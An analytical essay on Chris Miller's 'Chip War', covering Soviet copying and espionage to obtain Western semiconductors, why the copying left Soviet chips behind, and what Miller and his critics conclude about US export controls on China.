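# Chris Miller's "Chip War": Soviet chip copying and its lessons for controls on China

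## The book and the Soviet programme to copy Western chips

*Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* is a history of the computer chip by Chris Miller, an associate professor of international history at Tufts University. It came out in October 2022, and the Financial Times named it Business Book of the Year. Most of the book concerns the United States, Japan, Taiwan and China. Only a few chapters cover the Soviet Union, but Miller is a historian of Russia by training, and his earlier books include one on Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to save the Soviet economy.

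In *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?*, a podcast interview, Miller (2022) described the puzzle that prompted his work: the Soviet Union built its own atomic weapons and launched the first satellite and the first person into space, yet it never mastered computing power. His short answer, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, was that the country could never manufacture cutting-edge chips. Miller had set out to write about weapons. He told the investment firm William Blair that he wanted to know why Soviet industry fell short on munitions that could hit a target precisely from hundreds of miles away, and that this question led him to semiconductors. So the Soviet chapters are about military power at least as much as industry.

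Chip War was published days before 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the software and machines for making them. Miller wrote his Soviet chapters before that decision, but readers have treated them as a commentary on it because the United States had once tried to keep chip technology from the Soviet Union, which tried to steal it.

### Chips, Moore's law and CoCom

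A chip, also called an integrated circuit or a semiconductor, is a piece of silicon carrying many transistors. These are tiny switches that represent the ones and zeros of digital computing, on for one and off for zero. A factory called a fab makes chips by coating a disc of silicon with chemicals and shining light on it in a pattern. The chemicals react to the light, which lets the fab etch the pattern into the silicon. This way of printing patterns is called lithography. The fab repeats it many times, with other treatments in between, and by Miller's count the whole process now has some 2,000 steps. A fault at any step can spoil a chip, so producers watch their yield, the share of chips that work. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that print with it, and they cost about $150 million each in 2022.

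Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the American chipmaker Intel. In 1965 he noticed that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip was doubling every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling about every two years, which still means 32 times as many transistors after a decade. The law is a prediction about an industry rather than a law of nature. Chipmakers name each generation of the technology, or node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

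The United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno describe it in *Hard Then, Harder Now* as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty behind it. Members met in Paris and negotiated lists of banned goods, including many with both civilian and military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were warmer, there were thousands of exceptions each year. Members could also veto one another's sales, according to Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024).

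### Zelenograd and the order to copy

Miller's Soviet story starts with two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant. Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg’s Lesser Known Associates*, places both men in the circle of Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage. Barr and Sarant passed American secrets to Moscow during the Second World War and disappeared in 1950. Usdin's book on the pair, whose chapters include *Leningrad Design Bureau, 1965–1973*, follows them to Prague, then to a Soviet laboratory in 1956, and to Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, from 1962 to 1965. By then Sarant was using the name Filipp Staros and Barr the name Iosif Berg.

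The two defectors tried to convince their Soviet hosts that future computers would run on tiny solid-state parts, an idea that contradicted established Soviet science, and they won the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to the Computer History Museum. According to Miller, they persuaded the leadership to pay for a Soviet Silicon Valley, which became Zelenograd.

The defectors' share of the credit for Zelenograd is hard to determine. The Computer History Museum's *The Origins of Zelenograd* explains that Usdin drew partly on interviews, letters and a personal friendship with Barr, who was hardly a neutral witness to his own importance. The project also predated the Americans' involvement. Soviet planners had chosen the site in 1958 for a town with light industry, and builders had since put up housing but almost no factories. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge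 of Soviet microelectronics, was already preparing to put a research centre there and needed Khrushchev's consent, which the defectors probably helped to win.

The book's best-known Soviet scene, which opens chapter 8, also centres on Shokin. Around the time Khrushchev backed Zelenograd, a Soviet semiconductor expert named Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania. His luggage contained a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Shokin called Malin and other engineers into his office and examined the chip under a microscope. He told them to copy it "one-for-one" and gave them three months.

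The copying took about seven years. *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the collectors' site CPU Shack, reprints the scene and traces what became of the order. The SN51 was a family of logic circuits, and the models for copying were its first six members, which initially sold for over $400 apiece. Malin's department at a Moscow institute opened the cases, copied the layout of transistors and resistors under a microscope, and turned the results into working drawings. Making the circuits in quantity was harder. It took more than 300 operations, and Malin's team of 250 people had to master all of them from scratch, including designing machines for washing and coating the silicon. Setting up pilot production lasted from 1962 to 1965. A plant at Fryazino, near Moscow, began preparing for manufacture in 1967 and really started only in 1969.

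Soviet engineers did not keep strictly to "one-for-one" copying. They copied all six of the original American circuits but only three of the ten that Texas Instruments added later. CPU Shack also lists eleven Soviet circuits in the same series with no American counterpart, so Soviet designers could evidently do more than copy. Copying nonetheless remained the general policy. In 1985 the American defence department judged that most Soviet chips were derived from Western originals. Soviet engineers modelled one microprocessor so closely on Intel's 8080A that they worked the American part number into its name, KR580IK80A, and Soviet weapons had carried direct copies of a Texas Instruments chip family since the mid-1970s.

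### How Directorate T worked

Copying on this scale required a steady supply of Western chips, and of Western machines to make the copies. Much of the work of obtaining them fell to Directorate T, the KGB's branch for scientific and technical espionage. Sources disagree about when it was founded. Lind and Mastanduno, citing page 141 of *Chip War*, date it to 1963. Gus Weiss, an American official who spent the 1970s trying to interest his government in the problem, dates it to 1970. His article in the CIA's journal, *Duping the Soviets*, describes a new unit that the Soviet leadership created that year to make up the country's lag in technology. Oleson, citing an unpublished paper by David Major, writes that the KGB set up a Tenth Department for the purpose in 1963 and raised it to a directorate in 1970, which would explain both dates.

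The upgrade came just before relations with Washington improved, and the directorate's field officers, known as Line X, made good use of the change. Weiss recalls leading Soviet computer and electronics managers who obtained visas to visit a maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island. Three days before arrival, they asked to add nearly every American chip and computer firm to the itinerary, which was legal and came too late for the Defense Department to object.

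The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is the fullest public account of the system. The Pentagon published it to argue for tighter controls and had good reason to stress the size of the threat. But many of the figures come from internal Soviet accounting, so they deserve more weight than outside guesses would.

Engineers at design bureaus in twelve industrial ministries started the process by requesting particular Western documents or equipment from the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The VPK ranked each request by how badly a project needed the item and how many other projects could use it, according to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*. It then set aside money and assigned the request to one or more collectors. These were the KGB, the military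 intelligence service (GRU), the East European secret services, and several outwardly civilian bodies such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the Academy of Sciences. A declassified CIA estimate shows that Moscow regarded all of this as intelligence work, whoever did it. Once the goods arrived, a state committee monitored how well the defence industries absorbed them, and the ministries reported how many roubles they had saved.

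In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet electronics ministry requested the Fairchild Xincom, an American machine for testing memory chips. It wanted one to copy and more for its production lines. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design. The Pentagon estimated that this saved several hundred man-years of development. The original machine could also help in copying other Western chips.

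The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them each year. Weiss puts Line X's success rate much higher, at two-thirds to three-quarters. The two figures could both be right, because the VPK's unmet requests stayed on the list for later years and Weiss counted only the KGB's share. About half of the requests that collectors met came from the electronics and communications industries.

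The Office of the Secretary of Defense put Directorate T at about a thousand officers, with fewer than 300 of them abroad, mostly trained scientists working under cover as science attachés or trade officials. Lind and Mastanduno instead write of about a thousand KGB agents operating worldwide to steal technology. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, all with scientific collection among their duties, and for several weapons ministries it filled two to ten times as many requests as the KGB. Lind and Mastanduno also cite *Chip War* (p. 144) for a figure of about sixty agents at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley who worked on obtaining chips and chip designs. The Pentagon did not list that consulate among the largest Line X postings, so the sixty may include officers from other services.

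Spies were good at getting documents and single samples, but to equip whole factories the Soviet Union relied on a second programme, which bought machines in bulk through middlemen. A dealer agreed terms with Soviet trade officials, often in Moscow, then bought the equipment through a company that looked like an ordinary Western customer. He sent it on through other countries under false descriptions or false licences, and Moscow paid by letter of credit. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. The West German dealer Richard Mueller at one time had more than 75 companies in six countries, many of them fronts. In late 1983 he tried to send seven powerful American VAX computers through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany to the Soviet Union, where engineers wanted them for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much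 of the shipment.

Far more equipment reached the Soviet Union, which by the Pentagon's count acquired over 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Some of these were not subject to export controls. In one early year, the illegal deliveries included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating the silicon, and ten aligners, which position the pattern for lithography. Middlemen also shipped finished chips, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

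### Farewell

Western governments knew little of this system until one of its own officers revealed it. Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and KGB officer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970, where a French electronics executive with ties to French counterintelligence once helped him hide a drunken car crash from his superiors. Back in Moscow, Vetrov evaluated the material Line X sent home, so he saw the whole programme. In 1980 he contacted the same Frenchman and offered to spy. Oleson recounts that from the spring of 1981 Vetrov passed his material to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets in a Moscow market. He asked for no money. Weiss attributes his spying to ideology, and Oleson suspects he also had a grudge against the KGB.

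The French gave Vetrov the code name Farewell. He supplied 4,000 documents according to Weiss, or some 4,000 pages according to Oleson. They included lists of what Directorate T had obtained and still wanted, the names of more than 200 Line X officers in the West, and over 100 leads to their recruits. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa on 19 July 1981 (the date is from a 2004 column in the Taipei Times), and the CIA received the papers.

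Weiss, by then on the staff of the National Security Council, read them that autumn. In January 1982 he proposed to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States use the list of unmet requests to supply the KGB with goods it wanted, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He thought the plan would help the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then have to distrust everything else that Line X had collected.

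Casey and Reagan agreed, and the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon carried out the plan with help from American companies. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Oleson cites a case close to Miller's subject, in which the president of Texas Instruments let Soviet agents intercept a chip tester in Rotterdam that would work properly for some months before failing. According to the Politico report behind Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR*, a separate FBI operation sold the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of sabotaged equipment through an Austrian-born Silicon Valley businessman. The evidence that the deliveries took place seems good. Their effect is less certain, because Weiss was judging his own idea when he called it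 a great success, and he didn't say how many failures it caused.

The CIA meanwhile briefed NATO governments on Line X, and the expulsions and exposures that followed removed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. This could no longer endanger Vetrov. He had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, investigators had then uncovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities had executed him, in 1983 by Weiss's dating. According to Weiss, Soviet technology collection never recovered from these losses.

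Weiss's claim is probably too strong. In February 1986 Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, reported to Gorbachev that his service had obtained a significant volume of documents on the latest Western science and engineering during the previous year, according to the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *KGB report* (2016). Chebrikov had reason to exaggerate, but Weiss concedes that some officers of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, escaped exposure, and the GRU had filled a large part of the orders all along. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took a milder view than Weiss in September 1985, judging that Soviet intelligence faced more difficult conditions worldwide but expecting it to continue collecting.

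## Why copying left Soviet chips behind

Soviet agencies obtained thousands of Western chips and machines, and Soviet factories produced working copies. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller says the Soviets succeeded in copying but stayed behind because Silicon Valley was moving so fast. In *Chip War*, he writes more harshly that the copying strategy "condemned them to backwardness". If he is right, better spying would not have saved the Soviet chip industry. Other writers put more of the blame on the Soviet economy or on Western export controls.

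### From a stolen chip to a working factory

An engineer with a microscope can trace the layout of a stolen chip but can't see how hot the furnaces ran, how pure the silicon was or how the makers set their machines. He has to work these out by trial and error, as Malin's team did with the SN-51.

Someone copying a chip also needs machines and materials good enough to hold the right settings once he has found them. Kenneth Flamm (2024), in a review of *Chip War*, points out that separate industries grew up in the West to supply chipmakers with increasingly complex equipment and materials, so a country that wanted to copy the newest chips had to import a growing list of them.

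Soviet factories limited what Soviet engineers could design. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's calculations. Most were meant for processors assembled from several simpler chips, each handling a few bits of data. A processor on a single chip is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to make. The paper concluded that Soviet production equipment had not been good enough to make them, and that designers had adapted American originals to what their plants could produce.

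Copying a chip takes years, and the leader keeps developing new ones in the meantime. The CIA matched six American processors with Soviet copies, which appeared four to seven years after the originals. The copy of Intel's 16-bit 8086 came six years after the original, when American firms were moving on to 32-bit processors.

### The arithmetic of a lag

Under Moore's law, the same delay leaves a follower further behind when the industry is moving quickly. If the number of transistors on the leader's chips doubles every T years, and a follower reaches each level L years later, the leader's chips have 2^(L/T) times as many transistors as the follower's at any moment. A five-year lag means 2^(5/2), or about 5.7 times as many, if the number doubles every two years, and 2^(5/3), or about 3.2 times as many, if it doubles every three. Flamm notes that the pace has varied a good deal over the decades.

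If the doubling time is constant, a follower who stays the same number of years behind also stays behind by the same ratio. If transistor counts double every two years, a follower five years behind a leader with 100,000 transistors on a chip has about 17,700. Ten years later, the leader has 3.2 million and the follower about 566,000. The shortfall has grown from about 82,000 transistors to 2.6 million, which must feel like falling further behind, but the leader still has 5.7 times as many transistors and the lag is still five years.

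So Miller's mechanism explains a constant lag, not a growing one. The CIA's dates fit this fairly well, since the three copies it dated to 1981, 1982 and 1983 came six, seven and six years after their originals.

For the lag to grow, each generation of chips has to take longer to copy than the last. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected this to happen. Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each chip, understand how they fitted together and master more complex processing steps, which would take better Western equipment and more time per chip. According to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), American experts whom the agency brought together in November 1986 thought that even a successful follower would probably stay at least one generation behind. They also reported that many Soviet officials had come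 to fear that following would let the country's own research wither, which would be another reason for the lag to grow.

### Markets, suppliers and ministries

Copying is only part of Miller's explanation. He told Freethink that chipmaking needs enormous scale to pay for research, and the United States had a vast civilian market to provide it. American firms could also draw on cheap labour in South-East Asia and technical expertise in Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union had neither advantage. According to the experts at the CIA conference, defence accounted for only about 7 per cent of Western chip production by value and 3 per cent by volume, while the Soviet Union had built its industry around military needs.

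The last cause Miller gives is ministry control. In his account, one official at a desk in Moscow, Shokin, committed the whole industry to copying.

These conditions would have hurt the Soviet industry even if it had designed every chip itself. Soviet engineers had some ability to design chips, judging by evaluations of the K587, a Soviet processor that reached an American firm in 1978, but the factories were weaker. A different order from Shokin might have produced stronger design teams, but it would not have given the industry purer materials, better machines or civilian customers. Copying seems to have been at least partly a response to these weaknesses, and Miller probably puts too much weight on the decision to copy.

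### The Soviet economy or CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that perhaps the most important cause was the Soviet economy's inability to put foreign technology into general use or improve on it. They rely heavily on Philip Hanson, who published a study of Soviet technology imports in 1981. Installing a new process put a Soviet manager's quota at risk, and success brought far smaller rewards than a Western firm could expect. Hanson found that imported chemical plants left their Soviet managers dependent on the foreign supplier. In one case, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

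The CIA found similar problems in computing. Secrecy kept research groups from knowing about one another's work, so they duplicated it. Design institutes and factories answered to different authorities, and engineers sometimes had to redesign a finished product to suit the plant that would make it. Foreign machines could also end up in the wrong place. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

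Lind and Mastanduno cite Miller in support of their view, but his explanation differs from theirs. If Miller's mechanism is the main one, even an efficient economy would have stayed behind as long as it kept copying. If the main problem is absorbing the technology, an efficient economy could have copied first and improved on the copies later.

CoCom's export controls may also explain part of the Soviet lag. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to Lind and Mastanduno. He was judging his own programme, yet he claimed only that the controls had contributed. Hanson, although he stressed absorption, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked for practical purposes,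 but they also describe decades of poor enforcement and think the critical Soviet problem was what happened to the technology after it arrived. Miller thinks people overstate the effect of the controls on the Soviet Union, a view that Flamm finds hard to reconcile with what Miller writes about China.

Experts at the CIA conference explained why export controls could matter even though so much equipment got through. The greatest Soviet needs, including microelectronics, were very hard to meet through imports without active Western participation, which the controls constrained. Smugglers could deliver a machine, and some even set it up and serviced it, but the buyer did not get years of help from its maker.

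The best-known breach of CoCom suggests how much that help mattered. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment. Between 1982 and 1984 the suppliers updated and tuned its software at the Soviet site, according to Galeev and Sastry. Soviet submarines became quieter as a result. This case is only an analogy, since it involved metalworking rather than chipmaking.

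### How far behind the Soviet Union was

Several American agencies tried to measure the lag. The table lists their figures with three others: a 1983 intelligence estimate from the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, a later account in Asia Times, and a judgement Weiss takes from Gorbachev's science adviser, Roald Sagdeev.

| Period | Lag in years | What the figure covers | Source |
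|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | More than 10 | Computers and microelectronics | Weiss |
| Mid-1970s | 10–12 | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1978 | 2–5 | Electronics | Mountain, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| 1983 | About 5, but up to 15 in some computing | Military technology | CIA |
| Late 1984 | 4–6 | Microprocessors | CIA |
| Late 1984 | 3–5 | Memory chips | CIA |
| 1985 | 4–6 | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
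| 1986 | 5–10 or more | Information technology | CIA |
| Late 1980s | 7–10 | Electronics | Asia Times |
| Written in 1994 | 15 | Computers and microelectronics | Sagdeev, in Weiss |

Weiss's "more than a decade" is compatible with the Pentagon's figures. He was describing the gap around 1970, before the acquisition drive, and the Pentagon estimated 10–12 years for the mid-1970s. Mountain's figure differs from both, perhaps because he was estimating something narrower.

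By the Pentagon's figures, the Soviet chip industry cut its lag behind the United States by about six years in a decade, so it covered some 16 years of American progress in ten. If transistor counts doubled every two years, the American lead would have shrunk from about 45-fold to less than sixfold. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a copier can never gain on the leader.

Two things make the improvement less impressive. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which was arguing for tighter controls, attributed most of it to imported manufacturing equipment. Soviet industry was gaining at least as much from using Western machines as from copying Western chips. The measurements also understate the American lead. The CIA compared the dates on which equivalent products first reached customers, and added that the lead would be at least several years longer if it could account for quantity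 and quality.

Estimates of the lag rise again after 1985, as the Pentagon had predicted. The rise also follows the expulsion of the Line X officers whom Farewell had named. Asia Times blames secrecy, purges and a lack of Western know-how. But the rise may be smaller than it looks, because the later figures cover different things, including software, and no source measured the lag the same way throughout.

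Whether the copying strategy failed depends on the aim. It never brought the Soviet Union level with the West, but the Pentagon thought it had kept nearly all the important military technologies adequate. A weapons designer could tolerate a five-year lag more easily than a firm trying to sell computers abroad.

### Flamm's objections

Flamm doubts that the failure was as clear-cut as Miller suggests. CIA reports did find Soviet chips behind American ones, but their writers cautioned that they were comparing chips on commercial sale. They had little access to laboratory models or to chips that Soviet plants made in small numbers for weapons. Flamm thinks the most sensitive military projects got advanced Soviet-designed chips, while poor quality and shortages hurt civilian industry most.

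American agencies also disagreed about Soviet microelectronics. By Flamm's account, the CIA was dismissive, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was more respectful. In the mid-1980s, the NSA found keystroke recorders inside typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices dated to the mid-1970s, and their integrated circuits, which were state of the art for that time, impressed the agency's engineers.

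Bugging a few typewriters takes very few chips, so the discovery is better evidence of what the best Soviet workshops could make than of what factories could produce. Still, it supports Flamm's point about how little the CIA could see. For its 1985 report, the CIA relied on civilian computers, which it assumed were a fair guide to military ones, and its analysts had no information that any particular weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor.

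Flamm's other main complaint is that Miller ignores learning curves. The cost of making a chip falls as a producer's total output rises, because the producer learns where the process goes wrong. The first firms into a market therefore gain a lasting cost advantage. Flamm adds that individual chip firms, with no ministry directing them, also tried to let others pay for research and then copy what they developed, usually with poor results.

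If, for illustration, unit cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total output, a producer with 100 times a rival's output has less than a quarter of the rival's unit cost, and one with 1,000 times the output has about a ninth. The CIA cited an estimate that non-Communist firms shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. It also noted that American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to volume, which quickly exposed faulty production steps.

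This objection changes Miller's explanation more than his conclusion. It links the small civilian market directly to the poor factories and gives a reason the lag would have persisted even if Soviet engineers had stopped copying.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also started from Western technology and caught up, so a country that follows the leader doesn't have to stay behind. American firms dominated the market for integrated circuits in the early 1970s. By 1986, Japanese firms had 42 per cent of non-Communist sales by value and American firms had 39 per cent. Flamm counts only three companies still competing at the leading edge today, and two of them are South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC.

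Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could learn openly from the American firms they were following. Sony licensed the transistor from Western Electric in the 1950s. In the 1970s a Taiwanese state institute licensed a chipmaking process from RCA and sent engineers there for training. Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from Micron in 1983. Such a licence can come with manufacturing settings that can't be worked out from a stolen chip, and with people who can explain them.

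Taiwan also recruited Morris Chang, who founded TSMC after a career at Texas Instruments, the maker of the SN-51. The Soviet Union had Barr and Sarant, but Galeev and Sastry treat them as rare exceptions in a country with little access to foreign engineers.

Exports supplied the volume that the Soviet industry lacked, and large foreign orders move a producer down the learning curve. TSMC still earns most of its revenue from American companies, according to Freethink. But success was not guaranteed, and Flamm describes a Taiwanese attempt to build a memory-chip industry in the 1990s as a failure.

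Comparing the Soviet Union with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provides evidence against the simplest version of Miller's argument, but it can't show whether CoCom or the Soviet economy did more harm. All three had both market economies and access to Western technology, and Japan was a member of CoCom. A better test would be a Soviet factory that received foreign technology with the supplier's full cooperation.

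The CIA described a complete plant that a Japanese firm built in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in magnetically coated wires. The contract included enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicates. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976 with a capacity of 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months the plant produced fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of what it could have made. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. One plant making one kind of memory is thin evidence, but it points more to Soviet difficulty in absorbing foreign technology than to CoCom's export controls. It also fits Miller's account of why copying left the Soviets behind, since the Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the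 plant.

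## What Miller and his critics conclude about China

If the Soviet Union was held back more by its economy than by copying, a country with a better economy, such as China, may still catch up. Miller thinks export controls can delay China but not stop it. Lind and Mastanduno quote his phrase that they can only "throw sand in the gears". Most of his critics accept that controls cause some delay, but doubt that the delay will last or that it outweighs the drawbacks of the controls.

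### Miller's case for controls

Miller gave his fullest defence of the controls in a mid-2023 email interview with Noahpinion, *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. His case rests mainly on the machines that make chips. He put the likelihood of China buying the most advanced lithography machines (EUV) through third countries at "close to zero", because their makers produce only dozens a year for a handful of customers. Moving one takes several aircraft, and ASML's staff stay on site to keep it working. Soviet middlemen could ship a furnace through a front company and leave the buyer to run it, but that would not work with an EUV machine.

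China could instead try to copy an EUV lithography machine. Miller thinks this would be easier than smuggling one but still extremely hard. ASML spent three decades developing EUV lithography in close collaboration with customers such as TSMC and Intel. A copy would need hundreds of thousands of parts that keep working together, including the smoothest mirrors ever made. If each part broke down once a year, Miller says, the machine would basically never work.

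A rough calculation supports his point. If a machine has N parts, each part fails on average once every m hours, and any failure stops the machine, it will stop about every m/N hours. With 100,000 parts that each fail on average once a year (every 8,760 hours), it stops about every five minutes. For the machine to run for a week between stops, each part would have to last an average of 16.8 million hours, or about 1,900 years. Real machines stop less often than this, since some parts can fail without halting production and engineers replace others before they fail. Even so, a country could copy the design exactly and still have a machine that breaks down too often to use in a factory.

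Miller also applies his explanation of the Soviet lag to chipmaking equipment. ASML was about to release a more precise generation of EUV machines, and other Western toolmakers regularly release new equipment, so he expected China to remain substantially behind even if it built a full set of its own EUV and related machines within five years.

Miller was cautious about extending the controls. China was already better able to replace American tools at lower levels of technology, so he thought wider controls were less likely to work.

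### Do controls push China towards self-reliance?

A common objection to the controls is that they force China to build what it would otherwise have bought. In *Chip Shots*, a review of the book, Arthur Goldhammer argues that denying China advanced chips will only hasten its efforts to make them. He compares the controls with Britain's attempt to monopolise textile technology in the early nineteenth century, which Samuel Slater defeated by taking his knowledge of British machines to the United States and developing better ones there.

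Miller replied in the Noahpinion interview that this gets the order of events backwards. Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, had called for less dependence on the United States since at least 2014, and were spending billions of dollars a year to achieve it. *Chips, Cyberweapons, and Larceny* (Yong Suk Lee, 2023), a favourable review in the CIA's journal, cites similar dates from the book but does not judge the controls. Xi gave a speech on technological security in 2014, and a year later the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to end reliance on foreign technology within a decade.

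Miller added that Chinese funding for chips did not seem to have risen because of the controls. He said Beijing had learned nothing new from them, since it already knew how dependent it was. He argued that critics would have to show that the controls led to smarter Chinese policy, and he had not seen anyone explain how.

The chronology refutes the claim that controls created the goal of self-reliance, but not the claim that they made the goal easier to reach. A Chinese phone maker that can buy American chips has little reason to choose worse Chinese ones, even if Xi wants it to. If it can't buy American chips, it buys from Chinese suppliers, giving them the revenue and production experience that the Soviet industry never got from a civilian market.

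Miller comes close to accepting this. He argued against widening the controls in 2023 partly because China was still spending billions of dollars a year on American chips, which funded American firms rather than Chinese research. In December 2022, he had told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that China would probably respond to the controls by making more of its own chips. Goldhammer also points out that Miller's book quotes the analyst Dan Wang, who thinks American restrictions "boosted Beijing's quest for tech dominance". So Miller has a stronger answer on China's intentions than on its progress.

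### The forecasts, and how Miller's views have changed

Miller made some of his forecasts before the controls existed. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in WWSG's *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, that he finished writing *Chip War* in early 2022. The book includes a forecast about EUV machines and a passage, reprinted in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, about the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American firm Nvidia designs most of them. The table also includes what Miller told Kuo and Noahpinion after the controls began.

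| Date | Forecast | Source | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | "Perhaps in a decade" China can build its own EUV machine. It will cost tens of billions of dollars and will no longer be cutting edge. | *Chip War* | About 2032 |
| Early 2022 | China needs "half a decade" to design competitive chips and the software around them, and "far longer" to manufacture them. | Energy Skeptic | About 2027 for design |
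| December 2022 | Controls will be "partially effective" at keeping advanced GPUs out of China. | Kuo | No date given |
| December 2022 | Controls will be "fairly effective at dramatically slowing" China's advance towards leading-edge processors. | Kuo | No date given |
| Mid-2023 | The likelihood of China buying advanced lithography machines through third countries is "close to zero". | Noahpinion | Any time |
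| Mid-2023 | The Chinese and non-Chinese chip industries will be more separate, and chips will be eight times as powerful. | Noahpinion | 2030 |

The two forecasts from December 2022 are hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome short of failure would count as "partially effective". The forecasts about lithography machines are much easier to test. China would have to match the pace in the last row, an eightfold improvement in seven years, which means a doubling about every two years and four months. At that pace, a country five years behind has chips less than a quarter as powerful as the leader's.

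By 2025, Miller was more worried about chips reaching China, though he still thought Chinese toolmakers were far behind. According to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), summarizing a July interview, a network of shell companies had bought several million chips from TSMC, and these had apparently gone to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that American controls had targeted since the first Trump administration. The scale surprised Miller because people had expected a few thousand chips to leak at most. He thought broad rules without serious enforcement were worse than no rules. He put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, five to six years behind TSMC, and Chinese toolmakers about ten years behind their foreign rivals.

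In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Miller (2025) responded in the Washington Post with an article on the risks to national security and to the American AI industry. He noted that Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic had publicly backed a bill to limit such sales. In 2023 he had stressed that selling chips to China brought money to American firms, but by 2025 he was giving more weight to what Chinese firms could do with the chips. The positions are compatible, because in 2023 he was discussing sales that the rules still allowed.

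Miller went further in a lecture in February 2026, according to Regan's *Chips and Chokepoints* (2026). He suggested that without the controls China might already have become a global leader in AI, and added that no country could make even a moderately advanced chip on its own. The suggestion about AI is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened if China had been free to buy all the chips it wanted.

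### Flamm's charge of inconsistency

Flamm thinks Miller contradicts himself. Flamm cites page 144 of Chip War for Miller's view that the effect of Western controls on the Soviet Union is overstated. Yet Miller writes on page 303 that restrictions on China "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon", and on page 329 that they demonstrate the power of the industry's choke points. Flamm says this leaves the reader wondering what changed.

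Several answers to Flamm are possible. Miller supplies many of the facts, but the arguments below are reconstructions, not replies he has given.

One answer is that far fewer firms now control the important steps. Flamm's own figures support this. In 1965, 17 American companies already made integrated circuits, and a high-volume production line cost about $1 million. Today a leading-edge line costs around $15 billion, and only three companies compete at that level. According to *Chip War*, almost nobody could make advanced chips without machines from five companies, three in California, one in Japan and one in the Netherlands. Governments can watch five companies more easily than the hundreds of dealers who supplied the Soviet Union. But controls work better on machines than on finished chips, which are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox.

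China also has more to lose than the Soviet Union did, because its chip industry developed using foreign equipment. According to Miller's figures in Energy Skeptic, China supplied 1 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools, 4 per cent of the silicon wafers and other materials, and less than 1 per cent of the software for designing chips. When the United States banned exports of the American tools that Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, depended on, the company's production stopped within months. Miller writes in *Chip War* that the ban destroyed China's most advanced firm in its field.

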